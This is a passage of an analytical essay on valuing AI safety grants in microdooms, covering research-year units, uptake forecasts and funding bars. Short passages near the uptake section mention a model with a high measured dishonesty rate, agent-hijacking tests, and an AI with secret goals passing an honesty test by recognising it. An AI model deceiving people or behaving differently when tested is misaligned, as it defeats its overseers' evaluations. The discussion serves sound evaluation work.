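The last row drew the strongest objection. A commenter found it absurd to value better AI policy in a country that can regulate all the leading companies almost the same as about $8 million for a good grantmaker. Alexander mostly agreed. His best counterargument was that influential think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy that much improvement.

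Others thought the question was too vague to support either view. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* defines a 5-point improvement as moving the centre of the range of possible US policies from the respondent's 50th percentile to their 55th. If the range is bell-shaped, that shift is only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Its value depends on how much the respondent thinks US policy could vary, and one commenter who saw little difference between those percentiles preferred the video makers.

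The people in the survey were no easier to compare. A commenter pointed out that one kind of policy worker was far less qualified than the technical researcher and the other far more qualified. The same commenter thought "exceptional" researchers could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. It was also unclear whether an extra researcher meant a year's work or a whole career.

The survey can't reveal the kind of contradiction Sempere found, because respondents valued everything against the same unit and never compared two other goods directly. An exchange rate between two of those goods combines two separate medians, so it may be one that no respondent believes. Suppose three people value A at 1, 10 and 100 researchers, and B at 100, 1 and 10 respectively. Both medians are 10, so A and B look equally valuable, yet two of the three think A is worth ten times as much as B.

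With these cautions, a funder can use the survey to price the running example without referring to existential risk. The fitted values were 1 for the paper, 2 for the tool and 10 for the trainee, so the whole grant is worth 1.3 trainees. At $125,000 per trainee, that comes to $162,500, so the funder would do better to leave the $300,000 with a good grantmaker. The pathway estimates, which valued the outputs at 1, 4 and 6 microdooms, give about $229,000 and lead to the same decision. Under the fitted values, the decision would change if a trainee were worth more than about $231,000. That is quite possible, since Alexander warned that the median came from a wide range of answers.

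### Attaching the anchor

Somebody has to guess an absolute value to express the grant in microdooms. One participant in the 2022 grants exercise estimated that a year of Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03%. Suppose, for illustration, that such a year is worth 100 papers like the one in the running example. The grant is worth 13 papers, so it would be worth 0.13 of that year.

The 0.03% could mean an absolute reduction of 0.03 percentage points (300 microdooms) or a reduction of 0.03% of the existing risk (30 microdooms at a 10% baseline). The table also includes a more optimistic anchor of 3,000 microdooms.

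| Microdooms per Christiano-year | Paper | Tool | Trainee | Whole grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 300 | 3 | 6 | 30 | 39 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 60 | 300 | 390 |

The tool is worth two papers in every row, and a competing grant worth 26 papers would be twice as good as this one regardless of the anchor. The absolute figures depend entirely on one person's guess, and the published account gives no reasoning for it.

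Comparisons between outputs, however many there are, cannot set the absolute scale. Without at least one absolute guess, all the values could be multiplied or divided by a thousand and fit the answers equally well. Moss's regression treats an absolute guess as another comparison, with "one microdoom" as one of the items.

Most of the uncertainty in the final estimate usually comes from the anchor. If an evaluator is uncertain about the grant's relative value by a factor of 3 and about the anchor by a factor of 30, and the errors are independent, the grant's value in microdooms is uncertain by a factor of about 36. Knowing the relative value perfectly would only reduce that to a factor of 30.

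A year of Christiano's work is also an awkward anchor because its value is so far from an ordinary paper's, and people are bad at estimating large ratios. When Moss combined all six researchers' answers from the first exercise, the 95% interval for the value of Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times that of the reference document. An anchor close to the grant in value, such as a typical researcher-year, avoids such large ratios, but the top-down estimates of a researcher-year's value differ by a factor of 150.

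An evaluator can also use several anchors, such as the pathway estimates of 1 microdoom for the paper, 4 for the tool and 6 for the trainee. If their relative values are 1, 2 and 10, the grant is worth 13 microdooms when anchored to the paper, 26 when anchored to the tool, and 7.8 when anchored to the trainee. Fitting the regression to all three estimates and the three original comparisons gives 1.0 for the paper, 2.5 for the tool and 9.2 for the trainee, or about 13 in total.

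This makes the result less sensitive to a mistake in any one chain, but not to a mistake that all the chains share. They all start from a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the true risk is 1%, the grant is worth 1.3 microdooms, and the evaluator could not have found the error by checking the comparisons for inconsistencies.

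## Stop at research years or documented uptake

The anchor is usually the least certain number in a conversion, and a funder choosing between two similar grants can do without it. Suppose that grant A produces *a* units of an output, grant B produces *b* units of the same output, and each unit averts *k* microdooms. Then

**value of A = k × a, and value of B = k × b**

**value of A ÷ value of B = (k × a) ÷ (k × b) = a ÷ b**

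If grant A trains three researchers and grant B trains two equally good ones at the same cost, A is 1.5 times as valuable, whether each researcher averts 0.01 microdooms or 100.

Factors that two outputs share also cancel when their pathway estimates are compared. For example, two tools that test for hidden abilities might start from the same 10% baseline, and a developer who gets a worrying result might be equally likely to act on it, and to succeed, with either tool. If the first tool has a 2% chance of use and a 5% chance of revealing something new, and the second has 1% and 8%, the first is worth (2% × 5%) ÷ (1% × 8%) = 1.25 times as much. The funder needs to estimate only two of the five numbers in each chain.

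The shortcut fails when the outputs differ. Suppose one grant would pay for the running example's tool and another, at the same price, for three of its papers. The pathway estimates put a tool at 4 microdooms and a paper at 1, so the tool is worth more than the three papers. The fitted comparisons made a tool worth only two papers, so by that measure the three papers are worth more. To choose, the funder needs an exchange rate between papers and tools, but not an absolute value for either. The funder also needs an absolute value when the alternative is to keep the money, because it must then compare the grant with a funding bar.

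The shortcut also assumes that k is positive. If the output does more harm than good, A still has 1.5 times the effect of B, so A is the worse grant.

### Quality-adjusted research years

Two years of research are rarely the same output, so an evaluator who wants to stop there has to adjust for quality. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published models that do this with a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist's topic must be as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other work gets more or less credit through seven weights, which *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* sets out:

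| Weight | What earns a weight of 1 | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Role | research scientist | professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | average machine-learning researcher | 10 for an exceptional one |
| Labour | 40 hours a week for 50 weeks | less for part-time research |
| Relevance | adversarial robustness | 0 for topics of little use to safety |
| Productivity | career peak | about 0.5 midway through a PhD |
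| Time | work done now | 20% less for each year of delay |
| Retention | certain to be still working in AI | the probability of still being there |

Role and ability stay constant over a career and the rest change with time, so

**QARYs = role × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time × retention) dt**

with the integral running over 60 years. The evaluator does the calculation with and without the grant and takes the difference.

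In the post's simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates who graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who works on adversarial robustness until year 60. Without the programme, they would study something irrelevant. With every other weight at 1, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the group adds 11.6.

This example leaves out the time discount. Including it cuts the 11.6 to about 0.6, because at 20% a year even an endless career is worth at most five years of work done today. This limit is easy to miss. One evaluator credited each newcomer to the field with ten discounted years. Accounting for the discount and for the low weight on engineers reduced the result from 333 QARYs per million dollars to about 75.

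The Center argues for the discount on the grounds that new research topics tend to grow exponentially, so somebody who starts early influences everyone who follows. Others think the most useful safety work needs more advanced models, which would make later years worth more. At a 20% discount, a year of research today is worth about six years of research eight years from now. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, a year of research today is worth less than a quarter of a year of research eight years from now.

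A funder comparing similar grants can mostly ignore this dispute. In the four programmes that the post models, the weights for productivity, retention and time together reduced the absolute results by a factor of 20 to 70, but changed the ratio between any two programmes by a factor of at most about 3.5. Most of the discount cancels because it is nearly the same for each programme, but it would not cancel if one grant paid for research this year and another paid for teenagers to learn the basics.

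Relevance is a bigger problem, because it is the weight most likely to differ between two grants. By the post's own account, choosing between two plausible views of which topics matter could change the result by three orders of magnitude. Its inputs came from surveys of people who run such programmes and from the Center's own staff, and most were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought".

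Readers questioned those inputs. One asked how the weights for role and ability were chosen, and which numbers came from data and which from the Center's opinions. Another couldn't see how paying one scientist for one year could produce the 84 QARYs reported in the post's table. The answer was that the model assumes a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100, which small deductions for time and productivity reduce to 84. A third reader searched the published code for the tenfold ability, found every ability setting equal to one, and asked where the ten came from.

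The 84 is a useful warning because only one year of work went into it, and the rest is the evaluator's opinion of the person and the topic. A funder who can't reliably pick out people ten times better than average should expect about 8.

### From a QARY to microdooms

The models stop at QARYs because going further would need strong assumptions about how research affects the final outcome. The formula for small grants in the top-down section shows what those assumptions are:

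**microdooms per QARY ≈ 1.44 × (microdooms averted per doubling of research) ÷ (the field's total QARYs)**

If the baseline risk is 10% and each doubling of the field's quality-adjusted research years cuts it by 5%, each doubling averts 5,000 microdooms. Using the career calculator's total of 15,000 such years, described earlier, one more quality-adjusted year averts 0.48 microdooms.

It would be a mistake to multiply the Center's QARYs by that figure, because the calculator doesn't weight research by topic. In the running example, suppose the two paid researchers are average scientists at their peak and the tool and paper concern a topic of relevance 10. Their year is worth 17.9 QARYs after discounting. If the trainee becomes a scientist and works at half of peak productivity for the next four years, that adds 10.6, for a total of 28.5. At 0.48 each, the grant would avert 14 microdooms.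 But if the rest of the field works on topics that are just as relevant, its total is also ten times larger, at 150,000 QARYs. Each one is then worth 0.048 microdooms and the grant averts 1.4. (A careful evaluator would also discount the field's future work, which would raise this somewhat.)

So an evaluator needs a baseline risk, a return per doubling, and a count of the whole field's work, weighted the same way as the grant's. Nobody seems to have made that count. Even with all three, the conversion would cover only research. QARYs exclude the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, so a funder who also supports policy work needs a separate exchange rate for it.

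### Forecasts of uptake

An evaluator can also stop one step after the research, at uptake, meaning documented use of the research by someone who could act on it. In August 2026, FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, published forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking funding at the end of July.

The question was whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor would take a costly and publicly documented action that staked something on the project's new work. FutureSearch chose a suitable actor and action for each proposal, and excluded passing citations and attention on social media. Its AI forecaster then gave a probability for each of three donations: nothing, part of the request, and all of it. Five of the results were:

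| Proposal | Outcome to forecast | Full request | No donation | Full donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | two unaffiliated safety groups build on or cite its research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% |
| Abram Demski's research on trust between AI systems | two safety groups adopt it | $144,000 | 22% | 33% |
| Transluce | two leading AI companies or safety institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
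| Forethought | two official policy documents cite its research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% |
| Timaeus | two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

FutureSearch forecasts the effect of the donation itself because an ordinary forecast would mislead a donor. Donors mostly fund projects they expect to succeed, so a forecaster who learns that a project was funded will raise their estimate of its chances partly because the funding suggests it was already promising. The donor wants to know only what the money changes. The first probability, which assumes the donor gives nothing, allows for the possibility that others fund the project instead.

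Of the five projects, Timaeus has the highest chance of uptake without a donation, but a full donation raises that chance by only 3 points, because Timaeus has merged into a larger organisation with plans to hire dozens of people. A full donation raises Apart Research's chance by 22 points. According to the forecast's rationale, Apart would survive without the money, but on a smaller scale.

The gain already includes the chance that the work appears and the share of the work due to the grant, which are separate terms in the grant model. Multiplying the gain by either term again would count that term twice.

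The forecasts also show diminishing returns. Apart Research's first $200,000 adds 10 points and its next $620,000 adds 12. A funder needs this kind of detail to decide how much to give, and scores for whole proposals don't provide it.

FutureSearch cautions that uptake differs from impact, and that its table doesn't rank projects by how much they deserve funding, because the outcomes vary in importance and the requests vary in size. It left out proposals that didn't suit the question, such as shared offices and projects to raise public awareness. The forecaster never contacted the applicants, its rationales may contain errors, and it spends little effort on warning signs that barely affect the outcome. The exercise's author works for the company and disclosed this. The results are free but also advertise the company's product.

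A harder problem is that nobody will ever be able to check the gains. In 2029 people will be able to see whether Transluce met its target, but only with the funding it actually received. The most anyone can test is whether about 30% of the outcomes forecast at 30% happen, and a forecaster could pass that test while misjudging what donations change.

The outcomes also differ too much for k to cancel. Demski's research gains about 76 points per million dollars and Transluce about 5, but getting two safety groups to adopt a theory is very different from getting two AI companies to report results from a tool. To compare them, a funder has to estimate how much each outcome would reduce the risk.

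The chain for the running example's tool gives a rough idea of how to do that. Raising the chance that the dangerous system's developer uses the tool, from 2% to 20%, added 36 microdooms. If documented adoption by two companies would have the same effect, a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of that adoption is worth 3.6 microdooms. At Transluce's price, that would be $540,000 per microdoom. The figure of 36 microdooms is made up, and no forecast of uptake could correct it.

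### What documented uptake looks like

The best-documented successes are tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped to create. It asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Epoch AI, a research group, found it among the three most common public benchmarks in the biological-risk sections of AI companies' model cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *2025 in Review*, published by SecureBio, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks. In 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* described running the test on versions of an OpenAI model before launch, including one with safeguards removed.

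This is strong evidence for one step, that developers run an outside tool in time. The later steps are less certain. SecureBio itself says that how benchmark scores relate to real-world danger is an open question. Companies also report such tests unevenly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports with a reporting standard. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another.

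Governments use outside tools as well. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that CAISI had used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, to test how easily attackers can hijack AI agents. The US government's data catalogue now lists *AgentDojo Inspect*, an adapted version. Later uptake is harder to trace. NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports results on hijacking and mentions public benchmarks, but doesn't name the ones CAISI used.

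In the next step, a developer changes its plans because of a result. A relevant case is xAI, the company that makes the Grok models. In August 2025, it adopted a public honesty benchmark called MASK as a condition for release (xAI, 2025). MASK compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie, and xAI required a model to lie less than half the time. Few research outputs get uptake this explicit.

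Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a model that the company released anyway. xAI said the result raised no serious concern because the model was for programming and the company didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The rule had no exception for programming models. xAI (2025) kept the threshold in its December framework, but the version that took effect in June 2026 describes the company's tests for loss of control only as "a set of benchmarks" (xAI, 2026).

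Even full compliance might have achieved little. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. In one MASK test, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model with secret goals could answer honestly and remain just as dangerous, especially if it recognised the test. That seems logically right to me, so a forecast of MASK's uptake could have come true while the risk stayed the same.

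Some uptake leaves no record. Transluce says that its tool Docent, which analyses transcripts of AI agents at work, helped to align Anthropic's Claude 4. In the rationale for its forecast, FutureSearch accepts that many AI companies use Transluce's tools privately, and attributes the low probability to the companies' reluctance to credit toolmakers by name. A funder who counts only public mentions will underrate tools that companies use privately.

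All of these cases are successes, so an evaluator can't use them to estimate the 2% in the tool's chain. To estimate it, the evaluator would have to list every comparable tool that grants paid for in some period and count how many a developer used. The evaluator should also ask what developers would have used otherwise. For example, Anthropic gives away an auditing tool called Petri, so a similar tool funded by a grant now has to improve on a free one. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has used Petri, and Anthropic has since handed the tool's development to a non-profit.

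### Counting the same work twice

Research years, papers and uptake are successive stages of the same work, so an evaluator can credit a grant at only one of them. The pathway estimate valued the paper and the tool at 5 microdooms, which made the two paid researchers' time worth 2.5 microdooms per year. Listing the outputs and the years separately would count the same 5 microdooms twice and raise the grant's total from 11 to 16.

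Double counting is easier to miss when it is spread across several grants. One funder pays to train a researcher and claims credit for their next four years of work. Another pays the researcher's salary and claims credit for the papers. A third funds a workshop that leads an AI company to adopt a method from those papers, and claims credit for the uptake. Adding the three claims can count one result three times.

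Besides its products, a year of research may make the two researchers better at their jobs, or they may teach a colleague. An evaluator can add this benefit, but only as the improvement in those people's later work compared with what they would have done anyway.

### Papers and years when AI does the research

Any conversion factor per paper assumes that the average paper's effect on risk stays roughly the same, which may not hold when AI can help write many more papers. If the number of papers doubles and their total effect on risk stays the same, each is worth half as much on average, and an evaluator who still uses the old factor will overrate grants that promise papers. AI also makes substitutes for a paper easier to produce. The running example's paper was worth 1 microdoom partly because there was a 10% chance that nobody else would find an equally good fix in time. If other groups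 can have AI agents search for one in a week, that chance might be 2%, and the paper would be worth 0.2 microdooms.

A year of research is no more stable. Suppose that half of the field's 15,000 quality-adjusted years are in the past, and that AI makes every future year five times as productive. The total rises to 45,000, the running example's four years count as 20, and the grant's share of all research grows by a factor of 1.7. With the same return per doubling, the grant's value rises from 1.9 to 3.2 microdooms. But if the rest of the field becomes ten times as productive and the grantees can't afford the computing power to keep up, their four years are worth only 0.35 microdooms. A funder can no longer judge how much research to expect if an application states how many people the grant will employ but not what AI systems they will have.

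The QARY is also defined by hours of human labour, so a grant that spent all $300,000 on AI agents would produce almost no QARYs, however good the research was. An evaluator could instead measure output by the time an unaided scientist would have needed in, say, 2023. That would keep the unit fixed, but somebody would have to estimate the time for each project, and the estimate would be of little use for work that no unaided scientist could have done.

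Uptake should hold its value better than either, since AI companies can delay only so many releases and officials can write only so many rules. Mentions are an exception, because a company can easily add a dozen more benchmarks to a model card, particularly if AI runs them. A funder who relies on uptake should therefore give most credit to decisions that require the user to give something up, such as postponing a launch.

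## Check the result against funding bars and total risk

Dividing a grant's cost by its estimated risk reduction gives a price per basis point. In the running example, the pathway estimate was 11 microdooms, or 0.11 basis points, for $300,000, which is about $2.7 million per basis point. To judge whether that is cheap, a funder needs a funding bar, the highest price it will pay per basis point. Published bars range from about $5 million to $20 billion, partly because the people who proposed them were answering different questions.

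### Three questions about price

One of the three questions Sempere distinguishes is how much averting the risk is worth. Someone who values a year of life at $50,000 and expects each of 8 billion people to live another 40 years should value averting a basis point of existential risk at $1.6 trillion.

Another is the price that would match the best giving in global health, where about $5,000 saves a life. Reducing risk by a basis point saves an expected 800,000 of 8 billion lives, so the matching price is $4 billion. SoGive's *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* does the same calculation in pounds, then adds future people. On its largest estimate of how many beings could ever live, a basis point is worth £2.5 × 10^55, far more than all the money in the world, which is probably between £10^13 and £10^14.

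A funder with a limited budget also needs to know the lowest price at which it can buy risk reduction, which may be far below what the reduction is worth. Sempere once estimated that good headphones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in mental health and productivity. He would pay $6,000 if he had to, but an excellent pair costs less than $500.

Only this last question helps a funder choose among grants that reduce existential risk. Suppose one grant costs $50 million per basis point and another costs $500 million. Both are well below the $4 billion per basis point that would match global health, but the first reduces risk ten times as much for the same money. Sempere suspects that people have often confused the questions, and that this has inflated their valuations of work on existential risk.

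A commenter asked SoGive why a funder needs a bar when it could fund the best proposals in order until the money runs out. SoGive replied that a funder can save money for better opportunities later. A bar is therefore partly a forecast of what future applicants will offer.

The comparison with global health still matters to a donor who has not yet picked a cause. In 2023, Rethink Priorities calculated that work on existential risk is about ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets if it averts 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion, or one per $667 million. That figure includes only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and applies to a donor who cares only about expected value. A donor even slightly averse to making things worse would reject projects that, if they had any effect, had a 45% chance of raising the risk.

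The answer also depends on how much the distant future counts. Rethink Priorities launched a fund in May 2026 that divides donations among causes by combining 14 moral and empirical outlooks. Five of them, with 30% of the total weight, place no value on anything more than a century away. If an outlook gives substantial weight to the period after 500 years, most of the value of averting a catastrophe comes from that period. The weight given to the distant future therefore affects the choice between causes, but not between two AI safety grants that avert the same catastrophe.

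Short timelines affect the comparison less than one might expect. One of SoGive's commenters pointed out that if AI kills everyone in five years, saving a child from malaria adds five years of life instead of about 40. But if the chance of that is 10%, the expected benefit falls by only about 9%.

### Where the published bars come from

The most widely repeated bar comes from Linch Zhang, who suggested in 2021 that funders who care about the long-term future should pay between $100 million and $1 billion per basis point. He was comfortable with $100 million and inclined to accept $300 million for urgent grants. At $1 billion, he leaned against funding a project in full but would still pay for research and early development.

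Zhang began with one project that people had recently changed their minds about funding and worked out the price their decision implied. He then adjusted for his own optimism and for money that might arrive later. In September 2022, he warned that the figures were "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust" and worried that large decisions would depend on them. He saw more reasons to raise the price than to lower it, but he also thought that overspending does more harm than underspending, which favours a stricter bar.

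His worry was reasonable. Sempere used Zhang's range to put a dollar value on GovAI's work, and reports that another researcher derived a set of private estimates from it. Rethink Priorities' team for long-term projects, where Zhang worked, used a bar of about $500 million in 2022. Anyone who treats these figures as separate opinions is probably counting Zhang's several times.

William Kiely answered Zhang's question with a different method, starting from another researcher's guess that the Long-Term Future Fund does 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as global health grants. If saving a life through global health grants costs $4,250, a basis point costs between $34 million and $340 million. Kiely called this "a wrong method", because it assumes the cost-effectiveness that a funder is trying to find out.

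Zach Stein-Perlman first estimated that he would be comfortable paying $50 million of well-directed money for one basis point. He then imagined taking $100 million away from existing work in exchange for one basis point, and found he would refuse. He concluded that a fair price in both directions was closer to $25 million. A funder can test any bar by imagining both trades, since people who imagine only buying tend to name a safely high price.

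SoGive collected such answers and found that they clustered around $1 billion, with a reasonable range of $100 million to $5.17 billion. But its list mixes prices that a funder might have to pay with some of Sempere's earlier figures, which estimate what the future is worth and run from $99 billion into the trillions.

The $20 billion bar has a similar problem. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy said in an interview that the organisation had estimated a cost of $200 trillion per world saved. Dividing by 10,000 gives $20 billion per basis point. The estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, which Open Philanthropy used as a conservative example of something that could absorb a great deal of money. It wanted to see whether its long-term programmes could usefully spend the organisation's entire budget, and it thought work on AI was more cost-effective. The $20 billion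 figure is therefore a lower bound on how much good a dollar can do, and a funder who used it as a bar would accept almost any grant.

Bars should also change as funding grows or shrinks. The forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* suggests that the next percentage point of risk reduction might cost $10 billion and the one after it more than $100 billion. Those are $100 million and over $1 billion per basis point, the two ends of Zhang's range. In the other direction, Rethink Priorities' *Scalable longtermist projects* says the bar its researchers used in 2022 is probably outdated, because funding changed drastically when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed at the end of that year.

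### What the whole budget could buy

Sempere derives a bar from the money available instead of from anyone's feelings about particular grants. It would be a good outcome, he reasons, if funders spent everything they had and existential risk fell to zero. The average price they would then have paid is

**price per basis point = total budget ÷ total risk in basis points**

He put the budget at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk over roughly the next century at 7% to 30%, or 700 to 3,000 basis points. Dividing the budget by the risk gives a low of $1 million per basis point ($3 billion ÷ 3,000) and a high of about $21 million ($15 billion ÷ 700). Sempere's simulation gives an average of $5.4 million and a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million.

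Sempere thinks funders should be eager to pay this price, but that doesn't mean they should refuse to pay more. Removing all existential risk is an extremely ambitious goal, and a funder who can't find enough grants at $5.4 million will have to pay more or leave money unspent. The formula also gives pessimists a lower bar than optimists. If the risk is 30%, the same budget has to remove more risk, so each basis point has to cost less.

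Estimates from the middle of 2026 put that year's AI safety giving at about $1.8 billion, up from roughly $550 million in 2025. The total comprises about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million through Longview Philanthropy, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $100 million from the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic Ventures and less than $100 million from smaller funders. Several of these figures are guesses. Longview's, for example, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The total also counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another.

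An annual budget has to become a total before it can go into Sempere's formula. With the running example's 10% baseline, or 1,000 basis points, the results are:

| Spending on AI safety | Total | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 rate for ten years | $5.5 billion | $5.5 million |
| 2026 rate for three years | $5.4 billion | $5.4 million |
| 2026 rate for ten years | $18 billion | $18 million |

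The number of years left to spend the budget matters at least as much as the tripling of the budget. A funder who expects the dangerous period to begin in three years would get Sempere's original bar even with the 2026 budget.

At the other extreme, Sempere sets a limit of about $3 billion per basis point, above which a funder should definitely say no. He imagines a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year and cuts risk from 100% to zero. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about $32 trillion, and dividing by 10,000 basis points gives $3.2 billion.

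Sempere admits that this limit on what humanity could spend doesn't strictly bind a small donor, who might care more about the future than governments do. He treats a higher price as a warning that the approach could not solve the problem even if the whole world paid for it. The figure also depends on a starting risk of 100%. If removing a 10% risk took the same total spending, each basis point would cost $32 billion.

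Between these limits, Sempere suggests comparing a proposal with additional technical AI safety research, which he estimates with a model to cost a median of $27 million per basis point. This comparison is the most direct way to see what else the money could buy.

### Solving backwards

An evaluator can use a bar without first estimating what a grant achieves. The bar and the cost together determine the smallest reduction that would justify the grant:

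**microdooms needed = 100 × cost ÷ price per basis point**

The evaluator then only has to judge whether the grant achieves at least that much. The calculation also works for one uncertain step in a chain. In the running example, the tool was worth 4 microdooms, assuming a 2% chance that the developer of the dangerous system uses it in time. The last column below gives the chance of use at which the tool alone would justify the whole grant if the other steps stay fixed.

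| Bar | Price per basis point | Microdooms needed for $300,000 | Chance of use needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's lower limit | $5.4 million | 5.6 | 2.8% |
| 2026 budget for ten years | $18 million | 1.7 | 0.8% |
| Zhang, low end | $100 million | 0.3 | 0.15% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | $500 million | 0.06 | 0.03% |
| Zhang, high end | $1 billion | 0.03 | 0.015% |
| Sempere's upper limit | $3 billion | 0.01 | 0.005% |
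| Cotra | $20 billion | 0.0015 | 0.00075% |

A specialist might have a useful opinion on whether the chance of use is above or below 2.8%, but hardly anyone could usefully judge whether it is above or below 0.015%. An evaluator therefore has little basis for arguing about whether the grant meets the higher bars.

The top-down estimates for this grant, from 0.13 to 19 microdooms, all pass a bar of $500 million or more. A funder with a bar that high could skip the conversion, because the grant would pass whichever model was right. The lowest estimate fails at $100 million. Most fail at $5.4 million, where the decision depends on which model the funder believes.

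The pathway estimate of 11 microdooms passes even the $5.4 million bar, but only because the example is generous. If the trainee's later salary brings the total cost to $900,000, the requirement rises to 16.7 microdooms and the grant fails. The grant would also fail if the probability of delivery and the share due to the grant were both halved, which would cut the estimate to 2.75 microdooms. With either change, the grant would still pass the $100 million bar.

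In the 2021 discussion, someone asked Zhang whether he would also pay $100,000 for a tenth of a microdoom, the same rate as $100 million for a basis point. He said yes in principle, but added, "I don't know how you can get robust estimates that low." The time needed to find and assess such a small project also costs money, so a $300,000 grant should clear the bar by some margin.

An uncertain estimate can clear a funding bar on average even when most of its plausible values miss it. Buhl (2023), in *Speedrun*, spent about 15 hours assessing a plan to develop cheap, highly protective suits for pandemics. Development would cost $10 million to $50 million, and Buhl's model gave a median cost of $27 million per basis point, with a 70% interval of $1.8 million to $260 million. Buhl called this result very strong compared with Rethink Priorities' bar, but put little weight on the model, partly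 because it left out the cost of getting anyone to stockpile the suits.

Peter Wildeford, a senior colleague, then corrected how the model handled uncertainty. The original multiplied every result by a 50% chance of success, although a failed project achieves nothing. It also allowed negative probabilities. In the corrected version, the project fails half the time, and when it works, the 70% interval for the price is $26 million to $13 billion. The geometric midpoint of that interval is around $580 million, so the project misses a $500 million bar about three times in four, including the times it fails.

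Yet the corrected model's average reduction is 1.5 basis points for about $25 million, or $17 million per basis point, which clears the bar easily. About half of this average comes from simulated worlds in which the existential risk from pandemics is above 100%, because the code doesn't cap the risk. With a cap of 100%, the average falls to about 1 basis point, or $25 million per basis point. A funder with many grants should still use the average, but should first check that it doesn't include impossible worlds.

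### Adding up the claims

All grants together can't remove more risk than there is. Suppose that R₀ is the risk if funders make no grants, R₁ the risk after one grant, and so on up to Rₙ. If an evaluator credits each grant with the further fall it causes, the credits add up to

**(R₀ − R₁) + (R₁ − R₂) + … + (Rₙ₋₁ − Rₙ) = R₀ − Rₙ**

which can't exceed R₀. The starting risk R₀ may be higher than an evaluator's usual baseline, because the usual baseline assumes that everyone else's grants go ahead.

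The 2026 budget of $1.8 billion would pay for 6,000 grants of $300,000. If each averted 11 microdooms, one year's grants would lower the risk by 6.6 percentage points, and two years' would remove more than the 10% baseline. At $900,000 per grant, the reduction would be 2.2 points a year, which would still eliminate the baseline risk in under five years. If that is absurd, either the running example is much better than the average grant or 11 is too high. At the Pareto model's average of 343 microdooms per grant, one year of $300,000 grants would lower the risk by 206 percentage points, which is impossible at any baseline.

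Claims can also add up to too much even when every estimate is right, because two funders can each claim all of a result that needed both. Diminishing returns make the sum too low. In the logarithmic model with 1,100 workers, crediting each worker with the effect of adding one more accounts for only a seventh of the field's total. A set of estimates can therefore pass the test even if all of them are several times too high.

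A funder can make the test stricter by asking how much risk the field could realistically remove. Sempere thought 2 percentage points was a reasonable upper limit for what the field had removed so far. If ten years of spending at the 2026 rate removed another 2 points, the average price would be $90 million per basis point. If the marginal price is again seven times the average, the last dollars would buy a basis point for about $630 million. So Zhang's range is roughly what a funder should expect to pay if the field can remove a couple of percentage points of risk, while $5.4 million fits a field that could remove all the risk.

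In 2022, Zhang proposed a fund for projects that could each lower existential risk by more than a basis point if everything went well, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion. The fund would have given them between $30,000 and $10 million to get started. He worried that asking applicants for such numbers would produce bad models, and that the fund might back projects that "collectively save like 10 Earths", meaning that their claimed reductions would add up to more than the total risk.

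Part of the danger is the optimizer's curse, in which whoever picks the highest estimates also picks the largest overestimates. Suppose 100 projects are each worth 1 microdoom, and an evaluator's guesses are typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The ten projects with the highest guesses will appear to be worth between seven and eight microdooms each, on average.

Zhang thought the concern was overstated because the fund's staff would get better at judging models, and larger funders would examine each project again before spending tens of millions on it. Both replies are weaker for AI safety research. Nobody observes the risk that a paper removes, so staff would get little feedback, and a $300,000 grant for a paper is often the only funding decision anyone makes about it. Zhang intended the fund mainly for areas that people understand better than AI safety, and by September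 2022 he had no plans to launch it.

His other reply also applies to AI. Applicants and grantmakers who don't write down numbers also favour the projects they have overestimated. When the claims are numbers, a funder can at least add them up and notice that they total more than one Earth saved.

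## Find out why two conversions disagree

Depending on the method, the running example's $300,000 grant averts anywhere from 0.13 to 390 microdooms:

| Method | Baseline risk | Microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Relative values, optimistic anchor | not stated | 390 |
| Top-down, 2023 post, Pareto average | above 20% | 343 |
| Top-down, 2023 post, logarithmic, 350 workers | above 20% | 60 |
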